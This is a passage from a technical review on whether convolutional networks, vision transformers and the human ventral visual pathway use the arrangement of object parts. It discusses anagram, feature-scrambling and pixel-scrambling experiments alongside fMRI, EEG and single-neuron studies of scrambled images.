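General accuracy doesn't explain the range of scores. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels and the SigLIP network have similar top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (76.35% and 74.96%), yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Their architectures are much the same, which suggests that training caused the gap. However, Doshi and colleagues tested SigLIP by comparing each image with written category names, while they had the ViT choose among ImageNet classes and then grouped those classes into the nine animals. SigLIP had probably also seen more paintings, since ImageNet consists largely of photographs.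 Both differences could have helped SigLIP.

A preference for shape does not explain the scores either. Training on repainted photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, makes a network choose shape over texture more often when the two conflict, but it barely improved performance on the anagrams. The same was true of adversarial training, which teaches networks to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, and of a method that lets only the most active units in each layer respond. Across all 86 networks, shape preference and anagram performance had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can come to prefer shape by learning to ignore texture, without getting better at relating an animal's parts.

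### The BagNet control and what it leaves open

Moving the squares also changes what lies along their borders. The ear in one square might line up with a curve in the next to make a small, wolf-like shape, and a network could use such details without relating distant parts of the animal. Doshi and colleagues call this border hacking. They argue that the BagNets' near-chance scores rule it out, because BagNets can use any detail that fits inside their windows, including details that cross a border.

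The argument works for details up to 33 pixels wide. Each square is 64 pixels wide, so features 60 or 100 pixels across could span a border and cover most of a head but little of the body. A network with such features could solve an anagram by recognising the head. That would still require sensitivity to arrangement, but only at the scale of a large part, which is the intermediate form of hierarchical assembly, not the strong one.

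The BagNets may also have scored badly because they recognise paintings poorly. Geirhos and colleagues found that BagNet-33 rarely recognises repainted photographs and does much worse on them than ResNet-50. A network that can't recognise a painted wolf whose pieces aren't shared with another image will fail the anagram however it handles the arrangement, so a low score alone doesn't show that a network ignores arrangement. Accuracy on similar paintings of single animals would make the scores easier to interpret.

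Cropping causes a smaller problem. The images are 256 pixels wide, and Doshi and colleagues cut 16 pixels from every side before giving them to the networks. A square that loses about 44% of its area in the corner of one image can be intact in the centre of the other, so the two images no longer have exactly the same pieces. The BagNets received images cropped in the same way, so their low scores suggest that the crop provided little useful information, at least in details small enough for them to detect.

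### How far the interactions reach

In vision transformers, experimenters can test which distances between patches matter by restricting attention, the step in which patches exchange information. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention at one stage of the network at a time. Each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns, or, in the opposite condition, only from patches further away. The class token, a separate list of numbers that gathers information for the final label, could still draw on every patch.

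DINOv2 has to pass information between patches more than two steps apart to solve anagrams, and it does this mostly in the middle of the network. Restricting patches to their near neighbours sharply reduced its score, especially in the middle stages, while blocking the near neighbours made little difference. The ViT-B/16 with the lower score depended less on distant patches.

These distances are shorter than "long-range" might suggest. The nearest patches outside a two-step limit are three steps away. If they lie in the same row, their centres are 42 pixels apart, which is less than the width of one anagram square. The experiment shows that exchanging information only between very close patches is not enough, but wider limits, such as six or eight patches, would be needed to show whether DINOv2 relates an animal's head to its tail or only its eye to its ear.

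Doshi and colleagues used a second method that also works for convolutional networks. They measured how similar a network's internal responses were to the two images in a pair. They tested 60 pairs of each of three kinds: different animals made from the same squares, different animals made from different squares, and the same animal made from different squares.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images that shared squares produced the most similar responses. Just after the midpoint, images of the same animal began to produce more similar responses. By the end, responses to two different animals made from the same squares were no more alike than responses to two made from different squares. In ResNet-50, shared squares had the greatest effect in every layer, and responses to images of the same animal became only slightly more similar at the end.

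This agrees with Jagadeesh and Gardner's finding that networks trained on ImageNet respond similarly to images with the same features in different places. But the finding doesn't extend to every network, since EVA-CLIP's later layers clearly separate the two arrangements. Across all the networks, those with higher anagram scores tended to show a smaller effect of shared squares in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and a larger effect of the animal (0.80). Both correlations are expected, because a network must respond differently to the two images to label both correctly. The layer-by-layer results are more informative because they show where in the network the change takes place.

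Networks with high anagram scores also did better on several other tests, including recognising noisy images (a correlation of 0.81) and relying on the object instead of its background (0.76). A preference for shape over texture correlated less strongly with these two results, at 0.62 and 0.32. Sensitivity to arrangement might cause these advantages, but networks with more varied training data could be better at all of these tasks for separate reasons.

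### Tolerating a new arrangement and detecting it

Each test separates tolerance from blindness to a different degree, because a network that merely tolerates a new arrangement would behave differently in each.

| Test | Result for a network blind to arrangement | Result for a network that detects arrangement but can label objects without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or flipped silhouettes | Accuracy stays the same if the local contours survive | Accuracy may stay the same, or fall for objects that were close calls |
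| Finding the natural image | The network has to guess | The network succeeds if natural arrangements stand out from others |
| Object anagrams | The network gives both images the same label and scores zero | The network can label both images correctly |

The anagrams are the only test on which a network that doesn't use arrangement can't succeed, provided that border details and cropping don't help it. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a network uses arrangement, while a low score could also mean that it can't recognise the paintings. With silhouettes, a clear fall in accuracy would suggest that the network is sensitive to arrangement, although damaged contours could also cause the fall. If accuracy doesn't fall, several explanations remain possible.

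ResNet-50 kept most of its correct labels when Luo and colleagues shuffled photographs in a four-by-four grid, but it solved only 12 of the 72 anagrams, which use the same grid. In a shuffled photograph of a tiger, every stripe still counts towards "tiger", but the squares of an anagram have to suit two animals at once, so a network that mostly adds up local evidence has no basis for choosing between them.

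Networks that do well on both shuffled squares and anagrams are easier to find among transformers trained on images with text. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP tolerated shuffled squares almost as well as people did, and Doshi and colleagues found that the related EVA-CLIP and SigLIP networks were among the best at anagrams. CLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP are different networks, and no one ran both experiments on one of them with matched images. But the two abilities don't conflict, because a network can use the arrangement when the parts are ambiguous and do without it when a few stripes are enough to identify the object.

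## Networks trained on scrambled images and scrambled features

The networks in the experiments so far were trained on intact images, and most were shown scrambled ones only during testing. Such tests can show what a network relies on, but not what it could have learned from the arrangement of parts if the training images had required it. To find that out, researchers have trained networks on scrambled input and compared them with networks trained on the same input in its normal order. Farahat and colleagues scrambled a network's internal features, and other researchers scrambled the pixels.

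### Small features with and without their arrangement

Farahat and colleagues used the Sketchy, Animals and ImageNet image collections. Sketchy contains 75,471 black-and-white drawings in 125 classes, with outlines but no surface detail. Animals contains 37,322 colour photographs in 50 classes.

Farahat and colleagues first trained networks on intact images, using the five receptive-field sizes from 11 to 227 pixels. Accuracy rose with field size and then levelled off, and size mattered much more for sketches than for animal photographs. Networks with larger fields also have more weights, as noted earlier for BagNet, so they widened the 11-pixel network until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one. It improved only slightly on both collections, and on sketches it still did worse than an ordinary network with 15-pixel fields. A shortage of weights therefore does not explain why small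 fields do worse on sketches and animals. The control covered only those two collections, so it doesn't show how much of BagNet's loss of accuracy on ImageNet comes from having fewer weights.

Farahat and colleagues turned to feature scrambling because large receptive fields alone don't show that a network uses arrangement. The frozen base network produces a 28-by-28 grid of feature vectors for each image, with one vector every eight pixels. The follow-up network has four blocks with 3-by-3 filters, then global average pooling and a classifier. Its units combine vectors from the entire image. Farahat and colleagues reasoned that if networks only add up local evidence, a follow-up network should improve accuracy very little, and scrambling its input should make no real difference.

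| Filters in the follow-up network | Order of the feature vectors in training | Accuracy compared with the base network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | Normal | Much higher on sketches when the base fields are small; a little higher on animals and ImageNet |
| 1 by 1 | Normal | Slightly higher on all three collections |
| 3 by 3 | One random order, the same for every image | Somewhat higher on sketches with 11- and 23-pixel fields; no higher on animals or ImageNet |

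The 1-by-1 version controls for depth. It adds as many blocks as the 3-by-3 version, but each filter processes one vector at a time, separately from its neighbours. It helped only slightly, so most of the improvement on sketches must come from combining vectors. In the scrambled version, each filter still combines nine vectors, but they come from unrelated parts of the picture. Most of the improvement then disappeared, so the network had been using the way neighbouring features fit together.

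A fixed random order preserves the information about arrangement, because anyone who knew the order could reverse it. The follow-up network can't easily reverse it, because it applies the same filters everywhere. Two vectors that were side by side might end up 5 positions apart in one part of the grid and 20 apart in another, so no single small filter can find all such pairs. The experiment therefore measures how much a convolutional network gains when related features are close together. The gain that remained on sketches could come from the extra depth, or from a few combinations the network learned in their new positions.

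### Scrambling only at test time

Farahat and colleagues also randomly scrambled the vectors when testing the follow-up networks that had been trained on vectors in their normal order. Accuracy fell only a little on animals, more on ImageNet and a great deal on sketches. The loss was especially large when the base network had small fields. Animals and ImageNet both consist of photographs, so the difference between drawings and photographs doesn't fully explain the contrast.

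This version of the test has a weakness that the fixed order avoids. The follow-up network receives combinations of features that never occurred in training, and these might cause errors unrelated to the object's shape, much as the cut edges in a shuffled image can. As a control, Farahat and colleagues swapped vectors only between neighbouring positions. Accuracy fell far less, and they conclude that the larger loss came from disturbing the global arrangement, not from the scrambling process itself.

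The control is less decisive than that conclusion suggests. When the base fields are 47 pixels wide, neighbouring vectors share 39 of those pixels, so swapping them changes the input very little. Global scrambling can put sky beside fur and a hoof beside an ear. A network could tolerate local swaps and fail on global scrambling simply because the globally scrambled input is less familiar. However, the networks trained with a fixed random order could adapt to such combinations, and they also did worse than those trained with the normal order, so the two results support each other.

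### Zebras and water towers

Averages over a whole collection can hide differences between classes, so Farahat and colleagues repeated the test-time analysis class by class. They scored each class with F1, which combines precision (the share of images given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of the class's images that receive the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

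The scrambling ratio is a class's F1 after scrambling divided by its F1 before, so a class that falls from 0.80 to 0.40 has a ratio of 0.5. Recall alone would be misleading, because a network that labeled every scrambled image a zebra would have perfect recall for zebras, even though its precision and F1 would be close to zero. Farahat and colleagues included only classes with an F1 above 0.75 before scrambling.

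With 11-pixel base fields, the ratio ran across ImageNet classes from 0.05, where the network lost almost all ability to identify the class, to 0.91, where the class kept most of its score. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected classes, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A few stripes in a small window are good evidence for a zebra. The spokes, planks and hair in a picture of a horse cart occur in many other classes, so a network probably has to relate them to one another to recognize the cart. Zebras were also among the classes that best survived Burgert and colleagues' six-by-six shuffle, which used a different method and different networks.

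In the Animals collection, the ratio ran only from 0.61 to 0.96. The difference in class counts slightly exaggerates the contrast, because ImageNet has 20 times as many classes and its lowest ratio would tend to be lower for that reason alone. But even the most affected animal class kept 61% of its score, so the collections do seem to differ. Most animals have fur, feathers or markings that a small window can capture, and the collection contains nothing like a water tower.

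How strongly a class is affected also depends on the size of the base fields. The most affected ImageNet classes were highly sensitive only when the fields were small. A larger field can include both a wheel and part of the cart above it, and these stay together when the vector moves. The least affected classes were largely the same whatever the field size.

The sensitive classes also benefited most from larger fields in ordinary networks, as expected if these differences reflect a need for arrangement. On the 20 most sensitive classes, the 227-pixel network scored significantly higher than all four others. On the 20 least sensitive, it scored higher than the 11-, 23- and 47-pixel networks but not the 95-pixel one. Adding a follow-up network in the normal order significantly improved scores on the most sensitive classes at every base field size from 11 to 95 pixels, but on the least sensitive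 classes only at 11 and 23 pixels.

The networks' internal responses differed in a similar way. Farahat and colleagues measured how differently each network responded to pairs of images, then calculated how well these differences predicted those in the 227-pixel network. Networks with smaller fields gave worse predictions, especially on sketches. Within ImageNet, the 11-pixel network resembled the 227-pixel one less closely on the classes most sensitive to scrambling. For example, it responded similarly to jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which share colours and fine detail. The resemblance that Brendel and Bethge found between BagNet and ordinary networks may therefore be closer for some classes than for others.

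### The smallest patch a network can recognise

Farahat and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each picture that a network could still label correctly. They started with a correctly labelled image and cut four overlapping patches from it, one from each corner, each three quarters as wide and as high as the image. They enlarged each patch to 224 pixels and gave it to the network. Whenever the network labelled a patch correctly, they cut four smaller patches from it in the same way. A patch is a minimal recognisable patch if the network labels it correctly but gets all four of its smaller patches wrong. After five rounds of cutting, a patch is about 53 pixels wide and covers 5.6% of the image. After ten rounds, it is about 13 pixels wide.

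Networks with larger receptive fields could classify images from smaller patches. The 227-pixel network recognised zebras from just the face or some stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed a larger piece, especially in sketches. A network that detects only short curves needs many of them to be confident, because each one occurs in many kinds of object. A network that has learned the side view of a horse's head can identify the animal from that alone. When Farahat and colleagues grouped the minimal patches from horse sketches by the network's responses to them, they found groups for hair, heads in profile and legs.

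Part of this difference may come from enlarging the patches. When a 53-pixel patch is enlarged to fill the 224-pixel input, an 11-pixel window spans fewer than three pixels of the original picture, while the 227-pixel network's window still covers the entire patch. The small-field network might therefore need larger patches even if its features were just as distinctive at their normal size.

Comparing the follow-up networks largely avoids this problem, because their base networks have the same windows and only the order of the vectors differs. Adding a follow-up network that received the vectors in their normal order made the minimal patches smaller and closer to those of the 227-pixel network, while adding one that received them scrambled did not. This is good evidence that the follow-up networks used the normal arrangement to build larger and more distinctive features.

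The smallest patches aren't always recognisable, even when the networks label them correctly. When the networks couldn't identify an image, they tended to assign it to certain classes, so a nearly empty patch from one of those classes would get the right label. Many images in the Animals collection reached the tenth round for this reason.

### Why the useful parts are of intermediate size

Even on sketches, enlarging the base fields beyond 47 × 47 pixels (about 4.4% of the image) had little further effect. Farahat and colleagues concluded that networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, but found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects.

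They explain this as a compromise between two requirements. A good feature should be specific, meaning it rarely occurs in other classes, and it should also occur in most pictures of its own class. The complete outline of a horse in one pose is very specific but matches few pictures of horses. A short curve matches nearly every horse, but also nearly everything else. A horse's head meets both requirements reasonably well, so training a network to label pictures will tend to favour features of about that size.

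The 47-pixel figure is not a general limit, though. On the 20 most sensitive ImageNet classes, the 227-pixel network did significantly better than even the 95-pixel one, so features wider than 95 pixels seem to help with some objects. A 47-pixel feature, like a BagNet window, can also cover most of an object that appears small. The results fit the intermediate form of hierarchical assembly well and make the strong form unlikely as a general account, but a network could still relate most of a water tower's parts before labeling the tower.

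### Functions built from small neighbourhoods

Farahat and colleagues compared different inputs to the same kind of network. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every pixel. They wanted to know which visual tasks favor convolutional networks, and they based their experiment on a mathematical theory about functions with many inputs.

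For eight inputs, the theory considers functions of this form:

g(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈)))

Each function *h* combines only two values, and the results are then combined in pairs until one value remains. Functions built this way are hierarchically local, and hierarchical assembly has the same structure.

A deep network can copy this structure, while a network with one hidden layer has to handle all the inputs together. According to a theorem in the first version of the paper, *Hierarchically Local Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020), approximating such a function of *n* inputs to within an error ε takes on the order of

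- ε⁻ⁿ units with one hidden layer
- (n − 1)ε⁻² units with a deep network that has the same structure as the function.

With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, this comes to about 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors. Both figures are upper bounds on the units needed with ideal weights, which training may not find.

The saving comes from combining a few inputs at a time. Convolutional networks also apply the same filter at every position, but Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theory I* that this weight sharing is not the main reason for the networks' exponential advantage. Scrambling the pixels removes the advantage because it separates inputs that belong together. If x₂ and x₇ are swapped, the first small function receives x₁ and x₇, so it can no longer detect an edge between x₁ and x₂.

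A fully connected network has no such difficulty, provided that the scrambling is the same for every image. Its first layer multiplies the list of pixels *x* by a table of weights *W*. If *P* is the rearrangement of the pixels, the network can produce exactly the same responses by rearranging its weights to match:

(W P⁻¹)(P x) = W x

Every solution for the intact images therefore has an equally good counterpart for the scrambled ones. Deza and colleagues call this kind of manipulation deterministic scrambling because each pixel moves to the same new place in every training and test image.

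### Accuracy after the same scrambling of every image

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained a convolutional network similar to VGG-16 on three collections of small images, first intact and then with the pixels of every image shuffled into the same random order. He did the same with a fully connected network made from the convolutional network's last layers.

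| Collection | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, scrambling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 31.6 points, leaving it slightly below the fully connected network. It still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, because each pixel keeps its value and moves to the same new position in every image. A network can learn, for example, that certain pixels are usually blue in pictures of ships. Ivan recovered some of the lost accuracy by replacing the small filters with ones that sample pixels four apart, which raised accuracy on the scrambled images to 62%. Spread-out filters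 are more likely to include pixels that used to be neighbours.

Ivan also shuffled square blocks of the CIFAR-10 images, again in the same order every time. Accuracy fell considerably even with a four-by-four grid, although the network had trained on images with the same seams. This shows that unfamiliar edges aren't the only reason shuffling lowers accuracy. The blocks were only eight pixels wide, so the result is hard to compare with the shuffled ImageNet photographs described earlier.

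Deza and colleagues varied both the task and the scale of the scrambling, using CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Coarse-to-fine scrambling first exchanges the four quarters of the image, then rearranges smaller and smaller blocks. Fine-to-coarse scrambling starts with the pixels inside the smallest blocks, so the overall layout survives longest. Both end with completely scrambled pixels. The networks included VGG-11, two fully connected networks (one wide, one deep) with as many weights as VGG-11, a shallow fully connected network with 10,000 hidden units, and a tiny convolutional network with about 6,000 weights. They trained each network five times on each task.

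| Task | Networks that did best on intact images | Effect of scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | VGG-11 | VGG-11 lost its advantage; the fully connected networks did not change |
| Naming the object in images repainted in the style of paintings | Both convolutional networks | Much the same as for ordinary objects |
| Naming the class from which a synthetic texture came | Both convolutional networks, by a small margin | Very little for any network |
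| Estimating the average colour | The shallow and wide fully connected networks | VGG-11 improved until it matched the shallow network |

For object recognition, the gap between VGG-11 and the fully connected networks shrank as the scrambling increased. With completely scrambled pixels, VGG-11 did no better than the two fully connected networks of the same size. The tiny convolutional network roughly matched the fully connected ones on intact images, with only a minute fraction of their weights, and beat them on the repainted images. The advantage of convolution therefore doesn't come from having more weights or depend on the original textures.

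Average colour is the opposite case, because an average doesn't depend on order and a single layer can compute it exactly. Filters that detect local patterns don't help. The exact effect of scrambling seems to depend on the network, because in the first version of the paper, which used DenseNet-121, scrambling made no difference to the colour task.

The texture result is harder to explain. Deza and colleagues describe texture as local but barely hierarchical, and say that the flat accuracy fits the theory. But texture consists of small patterns such as stripes and spots, and completely scrambling the pixels destroys them, so a network that relied on these patterns should have lost accuracy. Deza and colleagues made each texture from noise coloured to match the original photograph, so the networks may have relied mainly on colour, which survives any rearrangement. The filters in the tiny network's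 first layer lost their horizontal and vertical patterns after training on scrambled textures, yet its accuracy hardly fell, which Deza and colleagues call puzzling.

The object result is weaker evidence for hierarchical assembly than the theory might suggest. BagNet also combines neighbouring pixels in small steps, so its window scores come from local functions too, and scrambling the pixels would ruin them. A convolutional network's loss of accuracy on scrambled pixels shows that it depends on local structure of some kind, but not that it depends on where a dog's head is in relation to its tail.

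### What a network can learn and what it has to learn

Deza and colleagues' experiment shows that a convolutional network's architecture keeps it from making good use of related pixels when they are scattered across the image. Farahat and colleagues kept the same architecture and found that its use of arrangement varied with the images, even from class to class. So a network may ignore arrangement because it could classify its training images without it, not because its design prevents it from using arrangement.

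Farahat and colleagues attribute this to networks' tendency to learn the simplest features that solve the task. If stripes are enough to identify every zebra in the training set, the error is already low, and further training does little to add a feature for the animal's shape. They suggest that this tendency could also explain why studies of silhouettes disagree about whether networks use shape, since the studies used different classes. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* found that trained networks, but not untrained ones, became less sensitive to small, smooth distortions of an image from layer to layer. Networks that lost more of this sensitivity tended to perform better. But smooth distortions leave the parts of an image in order, so the finding doesn't apply directly to scrambling.

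Making arrangement part of the answer tests more directly what a network can learn. In *Learning Spatial Relations with a Standard Convolutional Neural Network*, Swingler and Bath placed items from Fashion-MNIST on a larger canvas in arrangements such as trousers to the left of a shirt, with both above a bag. They trained networks to name the items and the relation between them. A network that only counts features can't distinguish trousers left of a shirt from trousers right of it, but a standard convolutional network learned general relations of this kind.

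A network that can learn some arrangements can't necessarily learn every kind of relation, because some are much harder. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) examines problems that depend on how the items in a picture relate to one another, such as whether two shapes are identical. The networks had difficulty learning these problems, and failed altogether when the images within each class varied too much to memorise. "Left of" can correspond to a fixed pattern of features, while "the same as" has to hold even for shapes that weren't in the training images.

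Farahat and colleagues trained separate networks on each collection, so success on sketches does not show that an ordinary ImageNet network has learned the same skill. They doubt that learning to label objects will ever give networks a strong preference for global shape, even networks capable of learning it. They propose training on other tasks, such as planning actions by trial and error, partly because handling objects may help children learn to attend to shape.

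## Graded-stimulus results that the scrambling findings weaken

About 20 years before BagNet, neuroscientists scrambled pictures in steps to find out what different visual areas of the brain respond to. Their results made hierarchical assembly seem plausible for human vision, and later comparisons between brains and networks seemed to support it for both. BagNet's features grow larger from layer to layer, but it ignores how the final ones are arranged. A brain area that worked the same way would produce several of the same results, which weakens some of these arguments.

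### Cortical responses to shuffled blocks

Most of these experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They focused on the ventral pathway, a series of visual areas running from V1, at the back of the brain, into the temporal lobe. In *Object-related activity revealed by functional magnetic resonance imaging in human occipital cortex*, Malach, Reppas and colleagues (1995) reported a region along this pathway that responds more to objects than to textures. Researchers now call it the lateral occipital complex (LOC).

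In *A sequence of object-processing stages revealed by fMRI* (1998), Grill-Spector, Kushnir and colleagues cut pictures of faces, animals and manufactured objects into between 16 and 1,024 blocks and shuffled them. The earliest visual areas, V1 to V3, responded about as strongly to the shuffled pictures as to the intact ones. Areas further along responded less to the most scrambled pictures, and the LOC was the most sensitive to scrambling. In *A hierarchical axis of object processing stages in the human visual cortex* (2001), Lerner and colleagues found a similar increase in sensitivity along the pathway and described it as a shift from local features towards whole objects.

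If an area responds less when the blocks become smaller than a certain size, it probably needs some structure larger than the blocks. But that structure could be a single large feature, and the area might not be sensitive to how such features are arranged. The weaker response therefore doesn't establish that later areas assemble what earlier areas detect.

Suppose one area detects features a 32nd of the picture wide, a later area detects features an eighth of the picture wide, and each responds in proportion to how many of its features are intact. By the arithmetic used earlier for BagNet's windows, shuffling 16 blocks leaves 82% of the smaller features intact but only 33% of the larger ones. With 64 blocks, the figures are 60% and practically zero. The later area would appear much more sensitive to scrambling, even though neither area registers how its features are arranged.

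Grill-Spector and colleagues found that many parts of the LOC still responded to pictures cut into 16 blocks. They took this as a sign that the region represents fragments of objects, which is a fairly modest conclusion. Their interpretation fits the intermediate form of hierarchical assembly, in which arrangement matters only up to a certain size.

Block shuffling also changes the balance between coarse and fine detail. Clark, Chilcott and Colombo (2022), in *The effect of progressive image scrambling on neuronal responses*, showed this problem in pigeons by recording from neurons in three visual areas. The birds looked at pictures of a human face, a pigeon's face, a basketball and some grain, either intact or cut into 20, 80, 208 or 1,209 segments. The average response rose with the amount of scrambling in two areas and fell in the third.

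This resembles the difference between V1 and the LOC, but Clark and colleagues doubt that the third area represents the shape of objects. Only 4 of its 44 visually responsive neurons responded most strongly to the intact objects and less and less as the scrambling increased, compared with 35 of 40 in an earlier study of the monkey temporal lobe. They suggest that the area may instead respond more strongly to coarse detail, meaning gradual changes in brightness. Shuffling disrupts coarse detail and adds sharp edges, so such an area would respond less to scrambled images even if it were not sensitive to shape. They recommend using filtered images to vary coarse and fine detail separately from shape.

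### Bending an object instead of cutting it

In *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, Freud, Culham and colleagues (2017) compared block shuffling with a method that makes no cuts. In each of two experiments, they scanned 11 people who saw objects at five levels, from intact to severely altered. They fitted a straight line to the five responses of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit. A positive slope means the voxel responded more to more intact objects.

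With shuffled blocks, the slopes were negative around V1, became positive further forward, peaked in the areas that respond to objects, and fell again towards the front of the temporal lobe. Freud and colleagues suggest that the most anterior areas may deal more with memory and meaning than with shape, although scanner images are also more prone to distortion there. The slopes rose and fell similarly along the dorsal pathway, which runs up into the parietal lobe and helps guide actions such as grasping.

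In the other experiment, they repeatedly bent each picture with smooth, random waves, as if it were printed on rubber. The result is still a single figure with a clear boundary, but people can't tell what it is. Most of the earlier pattern recurred, but the LOC's response depended less on how distorted the object was.

At the three strongest levels of distortion, people recognised fewer of the bent objects than of the shuffled ones, so the flatter slope can't be due to the bent objects being easier to recognise. Freud and colleagues conclude that the LOC represents the presence of a well-defined shape, not the identity of the object. The recognition comparison is imperfect because people in the block experiment saw the same object at every level and could have used one version to identify another.

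The experiment makes it doubtful that the LOC responds less to shuffled blocks because it can no longer put the object together. Much of the drop may occur because no single figure stands out from the background. But bending an object keeps its parts in order. A bent horse still has its neck between its head and its body, so the LOC may have kept responding to bent objects because it detected this arrangement.

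In a review published with *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, a reviewer objected that it was unclear which properties of the objects scrambling affected. Freud and colleagues did measure how much shape information survived, by comparing each figure's edges with the outline that a rubber band would make around it, and found that shuffling removed more shape information than bending did. The two methods therefore differ in strength as well as in kind, so a flatter slope is partly to be expected.

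Another of their findings doesn't depend on comparing the two methods. Within each experiment, they statistically removed the effect of scrambling level and found that activity in parts of both pathways still correlated with how well people recognised the objects. The responses therefore seem somewhat connected with perception, but the correlation doesn't show which features or relations recognition depended on.

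### Moving whole parts

*What Is Actually Affected by the Scrambling of Objects* (2017) tested arrangement better by moving an object's parts without cutting them. It scattered the parts independently, which removed the relations between them. The LOC responded less to the scattered parts than to the whole object, even though there were more separate items to see. Damaged features and the straight edges that block shuffling adds can't easily explain this result. It is the best evidence among these experiments that the LOC is sensitive to how parts are related.

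Kim and Biederman (2010), in *Where Do Objects Become Scenes?*, found something similar with pairs of objects. The LOC responded more to a bird perched on a birdhouse than to a bird beside one. The two pictures contain the same objects, so the difference must come from how they are placed, although interacting objects may also be closer together or form a more compact group.

*The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* located the LOC with pictures that control for a different property. The experimenters shuffled and rotated small squares only within the region that a rubber band around the object would enclose, so the scrambled version has roughly the same overall shape and size as the object. This rules out the explanation that the LOC prefers intact objects because scrambling spreads their pieces over a larger area. But the squares were a fifth as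 wide as the average object, so the cuts still damaged many of its features.

The preference for intact objects seen in fMRI also appears in recordings from single neurons. Decramer, Premereur and colleagues (2019), in *Single-cell selectivity and functional architecture of human lateral occipital complex*, placed arrays of tiny electrodes in the LOC of two people who were being assessed for epilepsy surgery. In one patient, 21 of the 42 visually responsive neurons responded more to intact shapes than to scrambled ones, and none responded significantly more to the scrambled ones. Only 2 of those 21 neurons also distinguished between individual shapes.

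The neurons' receptive fields had an average area of 473 square degrees of the visual field. A circle of that area would be about 25 degrees across, roughly the width of a spread hand at arm's length. A neuron with a field this large could respond to the layout of an entire object, or only to one distinctive feature anywhere within the field.

### Category patterns without recognisable objects

The pattern of activity across an area's voxels is another measure of what the area represents, and it can differ between categories even if the average response is the same. These differences are also a common argument for assembly, because an area that produces different patterns for shoes and bottles appears to have identified them.

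Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, tested this with pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes, which they phase-scrambled. Any picture can be described as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own width, direction, strength and position. Phase scrambling keeps each wave's strength but randomises its position, which turns the picture into a cloudy texture. They scrambled the pictures both globally, across the whole picture at once, and locally, within each of 64 squares separately.

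Coggan and colleagues first checked how much people could recognise. Participants gave a correct name, or other accurate information about the object, for 98.4% of the intact pictures, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones. Another 22 people viewed the same kinds of picture in a scanner. For each kind, the researchers measured how similar the brain responses were within each category and between each pair of categories, which gave 15 values. The values for intact pictures correlated at 0.88 with those for locally scrambled pictures and at 0.53 with those for globally scrambled ones.

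The ventral pathway can respond to shoes and bottles with category-specific patterns even when people can rarely recognise them. Such a pattern is therefore not enough to show that an area has assembled an object from its parts. It may reflect simpler properties that pictures of the same category share, such as the tendency of bottles to be tall and narrow.

But the result doesn't support a bag of local features either. Local phase scrambling destroys the features inside each square but leaves the square in its place, so a rough outline of the object survives. Block shuffling mostly preserves the features inside each block but moves the blocks. When Coggan and colleagues scrambled the whole picture, which also removed the outline, only bottles still produced a pattern reliably different from the other categories' patterns. Much of the similarity between intact and locally scrambled pictures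 thus seems to depend on coarse layout, which a classifier like BagNet can't use unless the object is very small.

The similarity was also incomplete. When Coggan and colleagues compared each person's responses to scrambled pictures with the group's responses to intact ones, the average correlation was 0.70 for local scrambling and 0.23 for global scrambling. Random variation between people limited the possible correlation to about 0.92. The gap between the measured correlations and that limit could reflect the object's category, or combinations of simpler features that both kinds of scrambling disrupt.

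*Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* used the same local method and found that V1, V2 and V3 all responded more strongly to the scrambled pictures. The category patterns were more distinct for intact pictures only in V3. Some sensitivity to natural combinations of features therefore appears well before the LOC, so an advantage for intact pictures can't always be taken as a sign of whole-object processing.

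Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, measured the timing of brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG), which locate activity less precisely than a scanner but can track it millisecond by millisecond. Category patterns emerged about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whether it was intact or scrambled. The patterns for locally scrambled pictures faded after 400 to 500 milliseconds, while those for intact pictures lasted until at least 800, long after the picture had gone.

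Responses to scrambled pictures accounted for all the explainable variation in responses to intact ones, but only at early stages of processing. Later stages must therefore depend on something that scrambling removed. This might be the arrangement of the object's parts, but it might also be its local features or its meaning, since people could recognise almost none of the scrambled pictures.

### Deeper layers and later visual areas

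Güçlü and van Gerven (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations across the Ventral Stream*, graded the features instead of the pictures. They ran photographs through a convolutional network and used each layer's responses to predict people's brain responses to the same photographs. They then assigned each voxel to the layer that best predicted its response.

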